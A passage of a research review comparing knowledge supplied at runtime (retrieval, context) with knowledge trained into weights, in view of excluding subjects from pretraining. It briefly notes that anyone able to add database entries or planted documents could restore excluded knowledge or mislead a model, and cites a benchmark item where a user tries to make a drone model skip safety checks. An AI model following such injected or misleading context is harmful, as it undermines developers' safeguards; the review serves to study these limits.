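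This result counts against trying to protect a piece of information by withholding a few documents from training. A model that can search for those documents gains at least as much from them, on average, as from documents it has trained on. Withholding a whole subject is different. The new pages in this experiment came from the same collection as the training pages, so they mostly covered the same subjects. A model that has trained on thousands of pages about disputed card payments can easily read a new one, but excluding the subject from training would remove all of those pages.

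Removing a whole subject from the pretraining data could raise or lower the premium. The model would know less on its own, so the store would have more to add. But the model might also understand less of what it retrieved, or fail to search for it. Singh and colleagues' experiment can't show which effect is stronger. Finding out would require models trained without a subject.

The same caution applies to their estimate of how many training tokens one stored token replaces. On Natural Questions, the figure was 0.23 for models trained on about one token per parameter, 2.7 at ten tokens and 13.6 at a hundred. Across benchmarks, the figure exceeded one above about five training tokens per parameter. It rises largely because additional general text helps a model less the more it has already been trained. The first documents about a subject new to the model might help it far more than additional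 general text does.

The benchmarks are also a poor match for the knowledge that exclusion would target. Most of the questions concern school science or everyday common sense, which web text covers thoroughly, and each has a short answer. None requires a model to work out how an organisation operates from its rules. Fang and colleagues' breakdown of MMLU by subject is somewhat more relevant. Retrieval raised a 6.4-billion-parameter model's score by 17.0 percentage points in international law and 17.7 in US foreign policy, among the largest gains in any subject. The model had trained on the documents it searched, so the gains show how much about these subjects it had failed to retain from training.

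### Answers that never appeared in training

Researchers need a model's complete training data to find out what it has seen. This data is available for nanochat, a family of small models trained on 97 million educational web pages. In *NanoKnow*, Gu, Jedidi and Lin (2026) searched those pages for answers to questions from Natural Questions and SQuAD, a reading test based on Wikipedia. For each question, they retrieved 100 pages, kept those that contained the exact answer, and had another language model check whether the surrounding text answered the question. They found answers to 66% of the questions from Natural Questions and 71% of those from SQuAD.

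When given no passage, nanochat models with about 2 billion parameters were more than twice as accurate on questions whose answers appeared on over 50 pages as on those whose answers appeared on one to five. Giving them a passage that contained the answer greatly reduced the effect of frequency, especially on SQuAD, but did not eliminate it.

The comparison most relevant to exclusion uses the questions whose answers were missing from training. The table shows results on SQuAD for a model with 1.9 billion parameters. "Exact" means the output contains the expected wording, and "judged" means another language model accepted the answer.

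| | Without passage, exact | With passage, exact | With passage, judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer found in the training data | 11.4% | 67.2% | 73.6% |
| Answer not found | 1.5% | 55.4% | 68.8% |

When given a passage, the model correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions whose answers were missing from its training data, up from almost none without one. Even with a passage, it did somewhat better when the answer had appeared in training, by 11.8 percentage points under exact matching and 4.8 when a judge scored the answers. Gu and colleagues conclude that knowledge in the weights complements the passage.

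But the two groups contain different questions, which could account for some of the gap. A long or unusually worded answer is less likely to appear word for word in the training data, and a model is also less likely to reproduce it exactly. This would explain why the gap shrinks when a judge accepts other wordings.

Even the smaller gap may not come from having seen the answer in training, since questions about well-covered topics may be easier anyway. So once this model had the right paragraph, not having seen the specific fact in training lowered its score by at most a few points. But it had still learned about the kinds of people, places and events in the questions, and it did not have to find the paragraph itself.

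Messier search results reduce accuracy more. Gu and colleagues tested another model of the same size on Natural Questions, and it got 49.2% right when given passages containing the answers. When they inserted four irrelevant but similar-looking passages between the answer and the question, accuracy fell to 37.8%. An irrelevant passage on its own lowered the score to 19.4%, from 22.6% with no passage at all.

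### Training a model to look facts up

All the models so far learned whatever facts they could from their training text and received a store afterwards. Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Limited Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, instead tried to keep facts out of the weights from the start. They trained models on about 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia after moving individual facts into a database:

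1. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked the facts in 1,000 documents. For example, it would mark "August 15, 1769" as the value for "Napoleon, birth date".
2. The researchers discarded the least reliable tenth of these markings and used the rest to train a smaller model, which marked the whole collection. This produced a database of 54.6 million facts.
3. They inserted a database query and its result into the training text before each marked fact. The sentence about Napoleon then contains a query for his birth date, the returned date, and finally the date in its original place.
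4. They trained new models to predict this text, but ignored errors on the returned values.

In the usual training loss, every token counts equally. Zhao and colleagues used

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}),$$

where $m_t$ is 0 for a returned value and 1 for nearly all other tokens. The model therefore learns to write the query and to use the result, but training does not reward it for predicting the result from memory. When it runs, the system pauses after each query and inserts the value from the database.

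The table compares models with 382 million parameters. The first column gives the percentage of statements in generated biographies that a trusted source supports. The second gives accuracy at completing factual sentences.

| | Biographies | Factual sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 14.0 | 52.0 |
| Limited memory, with database | 31.9 | 58.1 |
| Limited memory, without database | 12.8 | 38.5 |

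With the database, the small model wrote biographies almost as accurately as Llama 2 7B, which scored 34.0 and has 18 times as many parameters. It also matched the ordinary model on five tests of language understanding, so moving these facts out of the weights did little or no harm to general language ability, at least in models this small.

The exclusion was incomplete, though. Without its database, the model still completed 38.5% of the factual sentences. Some facts probably escaped the marking, and others can be guessed from context. The biography scores are weaker evidence that the method removed knowledge, because the ordinary model scored barely higher than the limited-memory model without its database.

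This design helps with safety because developers can remove a fact by deleting its entry from the database. In a test with 200 invented authors, Zhao and colleagues deleted the entries for 5% of the data, and the model lost those facts while keeping the rest. A query for a missing fact also fails visibly. But anyone who can add entries to the database can easily restore excluded facts without further training. A model with access to the open web has a store that its developers don't control.

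Zhao and colleagues moved only facts that fit the pattern of an entity, a relation and a value. A customer's balance fits this pattern, but the credit-card protocol does not. They note that extending the method to other kinds of knowledge remains difficult. They also kept everything the model needs to understand a relation such as "birth date" in the weights. Excluding a whole subject might remove that knowledge.

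### Current models with and without tools

A retrieval store can greatly improve accuracy on short factual questions. Fang and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from 2024, on SimpleQA. It answered 1.5% of the questions correctly without retrieval and 65.7% with it. Adding a second program to reorder the search results raised this to 74.0%. The questions suit retrieval because many of the answers are in Wikipedia, and the model only has to find and copy them. A frontier model would probably gain less, since it has already learned more of these facts in training.

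The gap is much smaller on Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026, scored 56.8% without tools and 64.7% with them, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, a web page that summarises Anthropic's report on the model. Tools reduced its errors by about 18%. Anthropic blocked known sources that discuss the benchmark and counted an answer as wrong if the model had found it in one of those sources.

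Labellerr's company blog post *Claude Fable 5 vs Mythos 5* reports that Claude Fable 5, a newer Anthropic model from June 2026, scored 59.0% without tools. That is 2.2 points above Mythos Preview's score without tools, but 5.7 points below its score with them.

Search probably accounts for only part of the 7.9-point gap for Mythos Preview, because the model had more than retrieval tools. Besides searching the web and fetching pages, it could run code, which helps with calculations. The system also condensed the model's context every 50,000 tokens, which let it work through up to 3 million tokens on one question.

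Mythos Preview could already answer more than half of these expert questions from its weights, so search had less to add. A small gap therefore doesn't imply that runtime knowledge is a poor substitute for training. The model's background knowledge also helped it choose search terms and understand the results. A model whose developers had excluded the subject from its training data would have more to gain from searching, but would have to search without that background.

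## Experiments that put the same facts in the weights or in the context

A model's scores with and without tools depend on both how well it searches and how well it uses what it finds. The claims that runtime knowledge is shallower and harder to integrate are only about how well the model uses information. To test these claims, researchers take facts the model can't already know, usually invented ones, and either put them in its context or train them into its weights, nearly always by fine-tuning. They then ask questions whose answers follow from the facts but aren't stated in them.

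### Reversals and syllogisms

Suppose a developer fine-tunes a model on the sentence "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". The model can then answer what Daphne Barrington directed, but it usually can't name her when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". Berglund and colleagues described this failure in 2023 and called it the reversal curse. A model that has the sentence in its context can readily answer both questions.

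Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, tested how far this contrast extends. They gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same statements by each route, either fine-tuning it on them or placing them all in the prompt. They counted the candidate answer that the model found most probable as its choice, so it had no chance to reason in writing. They used four main sets of statements:

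- Berglund and colleagues' 3,600 training examples about invented celebrities. For some celebrities the name always comes before the description, and the test supplies the description and asks for the name.
- A hundred comparisons in nonsense words, such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". The model must choose whether glon are less or more dangerous than femp.
- 69 pairs of statements that form a syllogism, such as "All glon are yomp. All troff are glon." The model must pick the conclusion, here that all troff are yomp, from six possibilities.
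- 2,200 short articles about 110 categories of animals and objects. The relations between the categories come from the real world, but nonsense words replace the nouns, verbs and adjectives, so that dogs become "gruds" and mammals "abmes".

The table summarises the results. The last column is for a model that Lampinen and colleagues fine-tuned on both the statements and inferences from them.

| Test | Fine-tuned on statements | Statements in context | Fine-tuned on statements and inferences |
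|---|---|---|---|
| Celebrities, reversed | Near zero | Nearly perfect | Similarly high |
| Nonsense comparisons, reversed | Weakest | Somewhat better | Best |
| Syllogisms | Above chance | Much better | Better still |
| Category articles, reversed | Above chance | Substantially better | Substantially better |

On the celebrities, the fine-tuned model scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four names. It always favoured names it had been trained to produce after a description, whichever description the question contained. On the category articles, the model did better with articles in the prompt than after fine-tuning, even though the prompt held only a random eighth of them. The researchers had cut the rest because a longer context interfered with the model's answers and many facts appeared in several articles.

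The model did poorly on one test whether the facts were in its weights or in its context. In this test, the articles mentioned a category only once, to name its parent category, so the model had to infer all its other properties from the parent. Reading the articles hardly helped.

Lampinen and colleagues produced the inferences in the last column by putting the training statements in a model's context and asking it to write out what followed from them. They used one prompt to have the model reword and reverse a single sentence, and another to have it link one document to all the others. Fine-tuning on the results matched or outperformed putting the statements in context. The inferences contain no new facts, but they spell out implications as sentences that the model can learn in training.

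*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) offers an explanation. Training on "Plato taught Aristotle" makes a model better at predicting that sentence, but doesn't prepare it to answer "Who taught Aristotle?", even if the model knows how to reverse a relation. The paper compares this with experiments from the 1920s in which rats that were not hungry ignored the food they passed in a maze, but went straight to it when they were hungry later. Similarly, a model with the original text in context can use it for a purpose that nobody had in mind during training. Models did better on many such problems when the researchers gave them the relevant training examples at test time. Writing out inferences before training can have a similar effect, but someone has to guess which ones the model will need.

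Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a procedure, which resembles a bank's protocol more than a list of facts does. They invented rules for transforming mathematical expressions, similar to the rules for taking a derivative, and tested models on combinations of rules that had not appeared together in the examples. With few examples, putting them in context again worked better than fine-tuning on them. Adding more examples improved the fine-tuning results but made little difference to the in-context results.

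Two of their findings favour training. A smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B, did worse on the syllogisms about the categories with the articles in context than after fine-tuning on them. The larger model's accuracy in context also dropped considerably when the researchers replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense. They suggest that a model makes poorer use of a long context when it has little prior knowledge of what the words mean. If so, a model never trained on banking vocabulary might use a bank's manual less well than these experiments imply.

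### Combining two facts

Dai and colleagues found that a fine-tuned model can learn every fact it needs and still fail to combine them. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) fine-tuned four models, including GPT-4o, on facts about invented people, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing". They reworded each fact 30 times. For 450 of the 693 couples, they also included the combined question, "In which city was Russ's spouse born?", in the training data to teach the models how to answer such questions. They then tested the models on the combined question for the other 243 couples.

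The models recalled the individual facts. They also mostly got the city right when they could first write that Russ's spouse is Hay, but they did no better than chance when they had to name the city immediately. Balesni and colleagues tried to fix this by storing the first fact of each pair in the model's early layers and the second in its later ones, so that the lookups could happen in order, but accuracy stayed at chance.

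Putting the facts together did help. Llama 3 8B, one of the models, answered some of the combined questions immediately when both facts had been in the same training document. It also did so without fine-tuning when both facts were in its prompt, mixed with facts about ten other couples. Balesni and colleagues suggest that attention can process both facts at once in a prompt, so the model doesn't have to retrieve either from its weights.

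They argue that the model fails because training teaches it to produce "Hay" as an answer, whereas the second lookup needs "Hay" as its input. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, found evidence for something similar in small transformers trained from scratch on symbolic facts. These models could combine two facts they had learned only if the second had also served as a second step in training. The lower layers worked out the intermediate entity correctly, but for facts learned singly, the upper layers had learned only to turn a finished answer into output. Running the same layers twice improved performance substantially.

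That remedy may not carry over to ordinary language-model training, which trains a model to predict every token. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested models on questions whose intermediate entity had never appeared in a two-step training example. Standard transformers and transformers that repeat their layers answered almost none of them. Zhang and Chen then built three versions of a model that passes the intermediate entity on as if it were an input word. Two versions solved nearly all the questions when trained only to predict answers, but when they were trained to predict every token, their accuracy rose and then declined.

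Models combine a fine-tuned fact more easily with a fact from pretraining than with another fine-tuned fact. In another experiment, Balesni and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on facts such as an invented person's favourite programming language, which was a real language. They then asked who created that person's favourite language, so the model had to combine the new fact with one from pretraining. The model recalled over 99% of the new facts and about 65% of the old ones, so it would have answered about 65% of the questions correctly if it had combined them perfectly. Without written reasoning, it answered roughly 20% correctly, compared with almost none when both facts came from fine-tuning. The researchers could not explain the difference.

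Newer models do better still. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and required an immediate answer. GPT-4, from 2023, got 9.7% right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, from 2025, got 31%. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, from late 2025, got 60%, and 34% on questions that needed three steps. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro did best when meaningless filler followed the question. Gemini's figures could be too high, because its reasoning can't be switched off and Greenblatt had to detect and discard answers that used it.

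Greenblatt also put the facts in the context, as tables that listed every possible value for each step. Claude Opus 4.5 had done worse than Opus 4 from memory, but when the prompt repeated the question and the tables, it correctly answered every two-step and three-step question and over 75% of the four-step questions. This task is easier than ordinary reading because the model only has to match one table entry to the next.

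Small models struggle to use facts even when they are in the context. In a later part of *Physics of Language Models*, from November 2026, Zeyuan Allen-Zhu gave newly pretrained models three birth years, three statements that someone was born in the same year as someone else, and a question. Guessing would score 33.3%. The best models, which had 8 billion parameters and were trained on a trillion tokens, scored only about 50%, and adding 500 tokens of unrelated text removed most of their advantage over guessing.

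A model must also combine what it reads with what it already knows. Given the prompt "Niagara Falls, Canada. Colosseum, Italy. Parthenon,", it has to infer from the context that the answer is a country, then retrieve Greece from its weights. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers*, trained tiny transformers on a symbolic version of this task. Pretraining stored the facts, but accuracy on such prompts was near zero. Fine-tuning on prompts covering half of the subjects taught the models to combine context with stored facts, and they could then answer prompts about the other half too.

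Models combined facts more easily when the facts were in the context than when they had learned them through fine-tuning, though written reasoning removed much of the difference. This contradicts the claim that runtime knowledge is harder to integrate, at least for small numbers of facts. For the customer with four account requests, an agent that has found the right documents can copy out each rule and work through the order of the requests. These experiments don't test decisions that depend on dozens of rules.

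### Finding a rule that no document states

A few sentences determine the answer to a reversal or a two-step question, but other knowledge is a pattern across many observations that each reveal little. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training can extract such patterns. In one task, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on distances and directions between known cities and places with names such as "City 50337". When asked which city this was, the model named the right one (Paris, for example) 56% of the time. It could also answer questions about the city's country and typical food, which were not in the training data.

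The other four tasks involved biased coins, arithmetic functions, mixtures of two functions, and logical variables that the model saw only in combination. GPT-3.5 did better than the baselines on all of them, though its accuracy was often low. It could write definitions for most of the simple functions after seeing only inputs and outputs, but it struggled with more complex ones. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on the four tasks where the researchers compared them.

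When Treutlein and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 up to 200 of the training examples in context instead of fine-tuning it on them, it did worse on every task. It essentially failed the tasks about cities, coins and logical variables. Going from 10 examples to 200 made little or no difference.

This is the clearest case in which a model understood facts more deeply when they were in its weights than when they were in its context, but the comparison favored fine-tuning. Fine-tuning used about 5,000 examples for each city, and the researchers chose the tasks to show what training can do. They did not let the model write out its reasoning about the examples in its context, and early trials with GPT-4 went better.

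Lack of information can't explain all of the failure, though. Two hundred distances are plenty to locate a city on a map, and about 122 flips are enough to tell a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. In terms of Chlon and Huang's law, much of the loss was decoding loss, meaning that the context contained the answer but GPT-3.5 could not extract it. A current model that can write out calculations or run code would probably locate the city easily.

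Some recent models are still weak at inferring rules from context. *HERO'S JOURNEY* (2026) tests this with text games. Some models that almost completely failed to identify the rule still succeeded more often than people who understood it equally badly. In at least one type of game, the models' success rose and fell with how much they could copy from the examples, not with how much the examples revealed about the rule. *CL-bench* (2026), which tests learning from unfamiliar material, found that models solved about 6% fewer tasks when they had to discover a rule than when they only had to apply one.

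Later work on fine-tuning found that models also pick up patterns in their own behaviour. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which Betley and colleagues trained models always to take the risky option. The models could then report that they were risky when asked about themselves. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) describes another experiment, in which the same group trained a model to give nineteenth-century names for birds. The model began to act as if it were living in the nineteenth century in other ways too.

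Treutlein and colleagues began with the case of a developer who removes every explicit statement of a hazardous fact from the training data but leaves indirect evidence. Their results also suggest that exclusion might fail in this case, because the model could infer the fact during training, without ever reading about it at runtime. They thought this unlikely for 2024 models in realistic cases, because realistic data is messier and the inferences are harder.

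### Training much harder on the same documents

Ordinary fine-tuning may be a weak baseline to compare with context. Lin, Berges and colleagues at Meta tried to improve it in *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025). In their method, a model reads a document and proposes ways of studying it, such as putting events on a timeline, making up questions, or linking a fact to others about the same person. It then carries out each proposal, and the text it writes becomes training data. In one variant, the researchers first tell the model what kind of test to expect.

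They trained Llama 3.1 8B on about 4 billion words of such text and tested it on two sets of questions. SimpleWikiQA has 3,449 obscure factual questions with answers in Wikipedia. FinanceBench asks about companies' financial disclosures. Its lookup questions mostly require finding a stated fact, while its other questions need calculation or logic. The last two rows show models that had the gold documents in context instead. All scores are percentages.

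| | SimpleWikiQA | FinanceBench, lookup | FinanceBench, all |
|---|---|---|---|
| No documents | 7.4 | 3.9 | 6.0 |
| Trained on repeated documents | 15.9 | 18.4 | 10.5 |
| Trained on paraphrases | 25.7 | 43.9 | 17.6 |
| Trained on generated questions | 47.9 | 44.2 | 17.2 |
| Active Reading, general | 63.3 | 66.2 | 26.8 |
| Active Reading, for a known kind of test | 66.3 | 61.5 | 25.2 |
| Gold documents, same 8B model | 65.9 | 84.7 | 44.4 |
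| Gold documents, Llama 3.1 70B | 90.6 | 92.5 | 57.4 |

On SimpleWikiQA, a model trained with Active Reading did as well from its weights as it did with the documents in context. On FinanceBench, the same model scored 18.5 percentage points higher on lookup questions and 17.5 points higher overall when it read the documents. Lin and colleagues conclude that reading the documents still works better for questions that need additional reasoning.

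Even the tie on SimpleWikiQA is partly due to the 8B model's poor reading of the documents it was given. That model had no training in following instructions, and it missed a third of the answers even with the right documents in its context. The 70B model, which had such training, missed fewer than a tenth. The table has no result for a 70B model after Active Reading, so it doesn't show whether larger models do better with the facts in the weights or in the context.

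A method that needs less compute trains a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, on each document and loads it into the model when a question needs that document. Tang, Ni and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding Parametric Knowledge Injection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, using 300 news articles published after their models' training data ended. They trained one adapter per passage, using the passage, a rewritten version and three questions with answers. They then gave the models the correct passages for each question as text, as adapters, or as both. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from Qwen2.5-7B, an open model.

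| | Single facts | Several facts combined |
|---|---|---|
| No passage | 13.7 | 18.0 |
| Passage in the weights | 21.7 | 19.0 |
| Passage in the context | 74.0 | 65.7 |
| Both | 80.0 | 74.3 |

The adapters alone taught the model very little and barely helped with questions that combined facts. Earlier work had reported that adapters outperform reading the text in context, but its scoring method penalised longer answers, and models with adapters gave shorter ones. Training an adapter on a handful of short texts also stores knowledge far less effectively than training on 4 billion words of Active Reading.

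The last row is more relevant to exclusion. With the passage in its context, the model scored 7.3 percentage points higher on average if it had also trained on that passage. Part of such gains may come from practice at answering questions. On HotpotQA, another set of questions that combine facts, Qwen2.5-7B scored 67.3% with the text in its context. Adding an adapter trained on unrelated passages raised the score to 73.0%, while adapters trained on the relevant passages raised it to 80.7%. In one of six such comparisons, with a smaller model, the unrelated adapter helped more than the relevant ones.

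So the claim that runtime knowledge is shallower has little support when the material fits in the context. Models did better on reversals, syllogisms and financial reasoning when they read the material than when they were trained on it. At best, heavy training matched reading or beat it by using inferences that a model had drawn while reading. The claim has more support when the knowledge is a pattern spread over thousands of examples, or when the model is poor at using text in its context.

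### When the context contradicts the weights

A document in the context may contradict what a model learned in training. Suppose a model learned that customers have 60 days to dispute a charge, but the bank manual in its context gives them 45. The attention heads that copy from the context make 45 more likely, while the feed-forward layers may still make 60 more likely. Both contribute to the same prediction, so a clear statement in the manual raises the chance of the right answer but doesn't guarantee it.

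Tang and colleagues tested this on 900 examples from ConFiQA, whose passages replace real people, places or things with plausible false ones. They counted an answer as correct if it matched the passage. All three models followed the passage more often when it was in the context than when it was only trained into an adapter, and most often when it was in both. Training on the false version weakened what the models had learned before, which made them more likely to follow the text in the context.

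A model that follows its context more closely will also follow bad context more closely. In another test, a keyword search supplied three Wikipedia passages for each question. The passages raised Qwen2.5-7B's score on questions about obscure subjects from 18.0% to 36.7%, but lowered its score on ComplexWebQuestions, a set of harder questions that combine several facts, from 33.7% to 26.0%. The model lost correct answers that it would have given from memory, perhaps because the passages contradicted what it knew or only because irrelevant text distracted it.

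A model whose training excluded dispute deadlines has no old figure to override, so it may follow the manual more faithfully than a model trained on banking. But it is also less likely to notice that a document is out of date, forged or about a different kind of account. That would make it easier for an outsider to mislead the model, and for anyone to teach it the excluded subject.

### Why fine-tuning is a poor stand-in for pretraining

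Most of these experiments compare giving a model facts in context with fine-tuning it on a small collection (a hundred comparisons, a few hundred couples, or the Wikipedia pages behind one set of questions). Pretraining data covers a subject in many kinds of text, which often include the implications that a small training set leaves out, such as the reversed version of a fact.

Several of the results suggest that such breadth matters. On the articles about animal and object categories, plain fine-tuning produced some correct reversals, which it did not do for isolated celebrities. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that related facts provided another way to reach the answer. For example, the fact that eagles have wings is a hint that they are birds. In Balesni and colleagues' experiment, models also combined facts from pretraining with new ones, but did not combine two facts that were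 both learned in fine-tuning.

Lin and colleagues found that their method worked better when it resembled pretraining. When they added more Wikipedia articles to the training set, recall of the original articles dropped substantially, even though the set still covered less than 2% of Wikipedia. They then raised the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) thirtyfold and mixed in much more general text. Recall returned to its earlier level with the same amount of training on the original articles.

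Closed-book tests can also miss knowledge that pretraining has organised. *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs* (Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues, 2025) tested models on what medical codes stand for, such as 57.95, the replacement of a urinary catheter. DeepSeek-V3, an open model, got 54.1% of the questions right when it answered directly, and 71.7% when prompted to work down through the classification, from the chapter to the group of codes to the code itself. The extra answers were already in the weights, and the model reached them through related knowledge. Putting a single page of the code list in the context supplies the entry but none of this structure.

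Pretraining does not prevent every failure. Balesni and colleagues note that other researchers have found the reversal curse in models pretrained on natural text, and even Gemini 3 Pro got 40% of Greenblatt's two-step questions wrong. Still, results from fine-tuning a model on a few hundred facts are weak evidence of how well it would understand a subject that appeared throughout its training data.

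The in-context side of these experiments has the same gap. Every model that did well with facts in its context had already learned from pretraining what a spouse, a director or a financial disclosure is. Even the nonsense categories kept ordinary grammar and familiar relations such as "is a type of". If two rules conflicted in a customer's case, a model without any background in banking could quote both, but it might not know that banks settle disputes before closing an account so that any refund can be paid into it. An experienced employee uses reasons like this to decide which rule takes priority.

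## Tests of learning unfamiliar rules and organisations from documents

Most of the experiments so far asked questions that depend on one or two facts. Someone who takes over a job in an unfamiliar organisation has to learn many rules, some of which interact, and apply them to cases nobody has spelled out. Four tests published in 2026 put language models in roughly this position, mostly using invented laws, products and companies that the models could have learned little or nothing about in training.

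All four tests measure only how well models work from what they read. None of them included a model trained on the same documents for comparison. A low score therefore shows that a task is hard for a model that reads the rules, but a model that had learned the rules in training might also have failed. Of the studies described so far, Lin and colleagues' comparison on companies' financial disclosures comes closest to supplying this control, and there the model did better by reading the documents than by training on them. The four tests can still show whether a model fails because it doesn't find a rule or because it misapplies one it has found.

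### Invented laws and manuals

CL-bench, which Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released in February, contains 500 contexts, each a body of material such as a legal code, a product manual or a set of measurements. Experts wrote 1,899 tasks, up to twelve per context, and spent about 20 hours on a typical context and its tasks. The input averages 10,400 tokens and includes everything the model needs, so the model doesn't have to search.

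The experts used three methods to make the material new. They invented some of it, including a fictional country's legal system with its own precedents. They altered real material, for example by changing a scientific definition. They also chose recent or highly specialised content that training data would barely cover. As a check, Dou and colleagues gave a model the tasks without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1% of them.

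When given the contexts, the ten models tested at launch solved 17.2% of the tasks on average. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did best, solving 23.7%. All ten could reason in writing before they answered. The table gives rounded results for the four kinds of task.

| Kind of task | Example | Tasks | Average of ten models | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning with specialist knowledge | Decide a case under a fictional country's law | 663 | 18% | 25% |
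| Applying a system of rules | Write code in a new programming language | 566 | 17% | 24% |
| Carrying out a procedure | Fix a product using its manual | 471 | 19% | 24% |
| Discovering a law or working in a simulation | Find out from measurements how electrons move in a magnetic field | 199 | 12% | 18% |

The last kind had the lowest average, 11.8%, because the models had to work out a pattern that the material did not state. Within this kind, GPT-5.1 solved 31.1% of the tasks based on experimental data but only 16.8% of those based on uncontrolled observations.

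These scores are low partly because the marking is strict. Each task has an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria, and Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the benchmark, notes that an answer counts only if it meets all of them. A model that met each criterion 90% of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about 17% of tasks with that many criteria.

But the models probably missed more than one criterion per failed task. Wizwand's leaderboard *Agentic Long-context Reasoning on CL-bench (test)* lists a May 2026 result for GPT-5-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, running with software that helps it handle long contexts. It solved 26% of the tasks and met 63.4% of the criteria. If every task has equal weight in those figures, the model met only about half of the criteria on the tasks it failed.

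Another language model, GPT-5.1, marked the answers. People checked its verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with more than 90% of them. Verdicts from two other models also matched those of GPT-5.1 more than 90% of the time, so its marking did not seem biased towards its own answers.

Dou and colleagues sorted the failures by cause, and a single answer could fail for several reasons. Depending on the model, 55% to 66% of failures involved ignoring something in the context, and 60% to 66% involved using the context incorrectly. About a third or more involved breaking an instruction about the answer's format. The better models ignored the context somewhat less often than the weaker ones but misused it about as often.

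One published failure shows both problems. Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given the manual for a fleet of delivery drones and told to refuse unsafe requests and offer a safe alternative built from documented commands. A user wanted an urgent delivery of hazardous material in gusting wind and told the model to skip the safety checks by using a command that isn't in the manual. The model correctly refused the made-up command, but its alternative left out the compulsory request for airspace clearance and didn't fill in the drone's number or destination, so it met two of the four criteria.

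A model that had learned the drone manual in training might still have made these mistakes. Like the fine-tuned models that Dai and colleagues studied, it might have recited the clearance rule when asked but left it out of a plan.

Two groups of legal tasks come closer to testing whether runtime knowledge is shallow. In one group, the model must find a provision in a set of regulations and apply it. Every model solved more than 29% of these tasks, and GPT-5.1 solved more than 40%. In the other group, the model gives legal advice, so it must identify the parties, weigh the evidence and argue from principles. Scores were much lower on these tasks, by more than 25 percentage points for Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max.

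A superficial understanding of newly read law would produce this pattern. But giving advice may be harder than looking up a provision, however a model learned the law. Telling these explanations apart would require training a model on the same invented law and checking whether its score falls less.

More reasoning helped GPT-5.1 a little, raising the share of tasks it solved from 21.2% at its low reasoning setting to 23.7% at its high one. On several groups of tasks, GPT-5.2, a newer model, did no better or did worse with more reasoning. It scored 5.6 points lower than GPT-5.1 overall, and more often lost track of chains of cause and effect in long contexts and broke constraints stated in the material. All the models scored lower as the input grew longer.

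Later results for *CL-bench* come from different models and set-ups. In June 2026, a public listing gave MiniMax M3 a score of 20.5%. GPT-5-mini's 26% is higher than any launch score, but the same model solved only 14% without one component of the added software, so part of the difficulty lies in how a system manages its context. Tencent, whose researchers helped create the benchmark, reported solid gains in learning from context for its Hy3 preview model in April. On *CLBench-V*, a related test from July that includes images, the best of six models scored 0.28 out of 1. All of these figures predate the strongest models of late 2026, so none is a good estimate of what current models can do.

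### A bank whose rules are spread over 698 documents

CL-bench gives the model the material it needs. In τ-Knowledge, which Shi and colleagues released in March 2026, the agent also has to find that material among the 698 documents of an invented bank. The benchmark has 97 tasks. A typical task depends on 18.6 documents and requires 9.5 tool calls, and the longest requires 33 calls.

Shi and colleagues built the bank by having language models write a structured list of products, with details such as fees and interest rates. The models then turned the list into articles that spread each product's details over several pages. People and models edited the articles as they wrote the tasks. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked that each task had a correct solution and that the gold documents were enough to reach it.

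The agent starts with 14 tools. Another 51 work only after the agent has found their names in the documents and unlocked them. The names end in digits, as in "get_closure_reason_history_8293", so an agent can't guess them from general knowledge of banking. Without access to the documents, agents completed only about 2% of the tasks. That 2% is explained by two of the 97 tasks, which only check that an agent doesn't make things up when information is missing.

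In one task, a customer has lost a wallet with bank cards in it and asks the agent to freeze a card. The request sounds reasonable, since freezing a card stops anyone from using it and the customer can reverse it if the wallet turns up. A correct solution goes roughly as follows:

1. The agent looks up the bank's policy for that particular card.
2. It checks the card's transaction history, because the policy depends on it.
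3. It works out that, for this card and this history, the bank's rules require a cancellation instead of a freeze.
4. It finds the tool for cancelling the card in the documents, unlocks it and uses it.

The benchmark compares the bank's final database with the correct one, so an agent that freezes the card fails, even if it is polite. General knowledge of banking helps the agent understand the request but also makes the wrong action look obviously right. The agent has to consider that this bank might have a special rule and search for it before acting.

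### Finding the rules and applying them

At launch, the best agent using search, GPT-5.2, completed 25.5% of the tasks. The best agent with the gold documents in context, Claude Opus 4.5, completed 39.7%. Because these are different models, the gap does not measure how much searching lowers a model's score. The table therefore compares each model's score with the gold documents to its score with its best search method.

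| Model | Gold documents | Best search method | Difference, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 39.7% | 24.7% | 15 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.3% | 20.6% | 16 |
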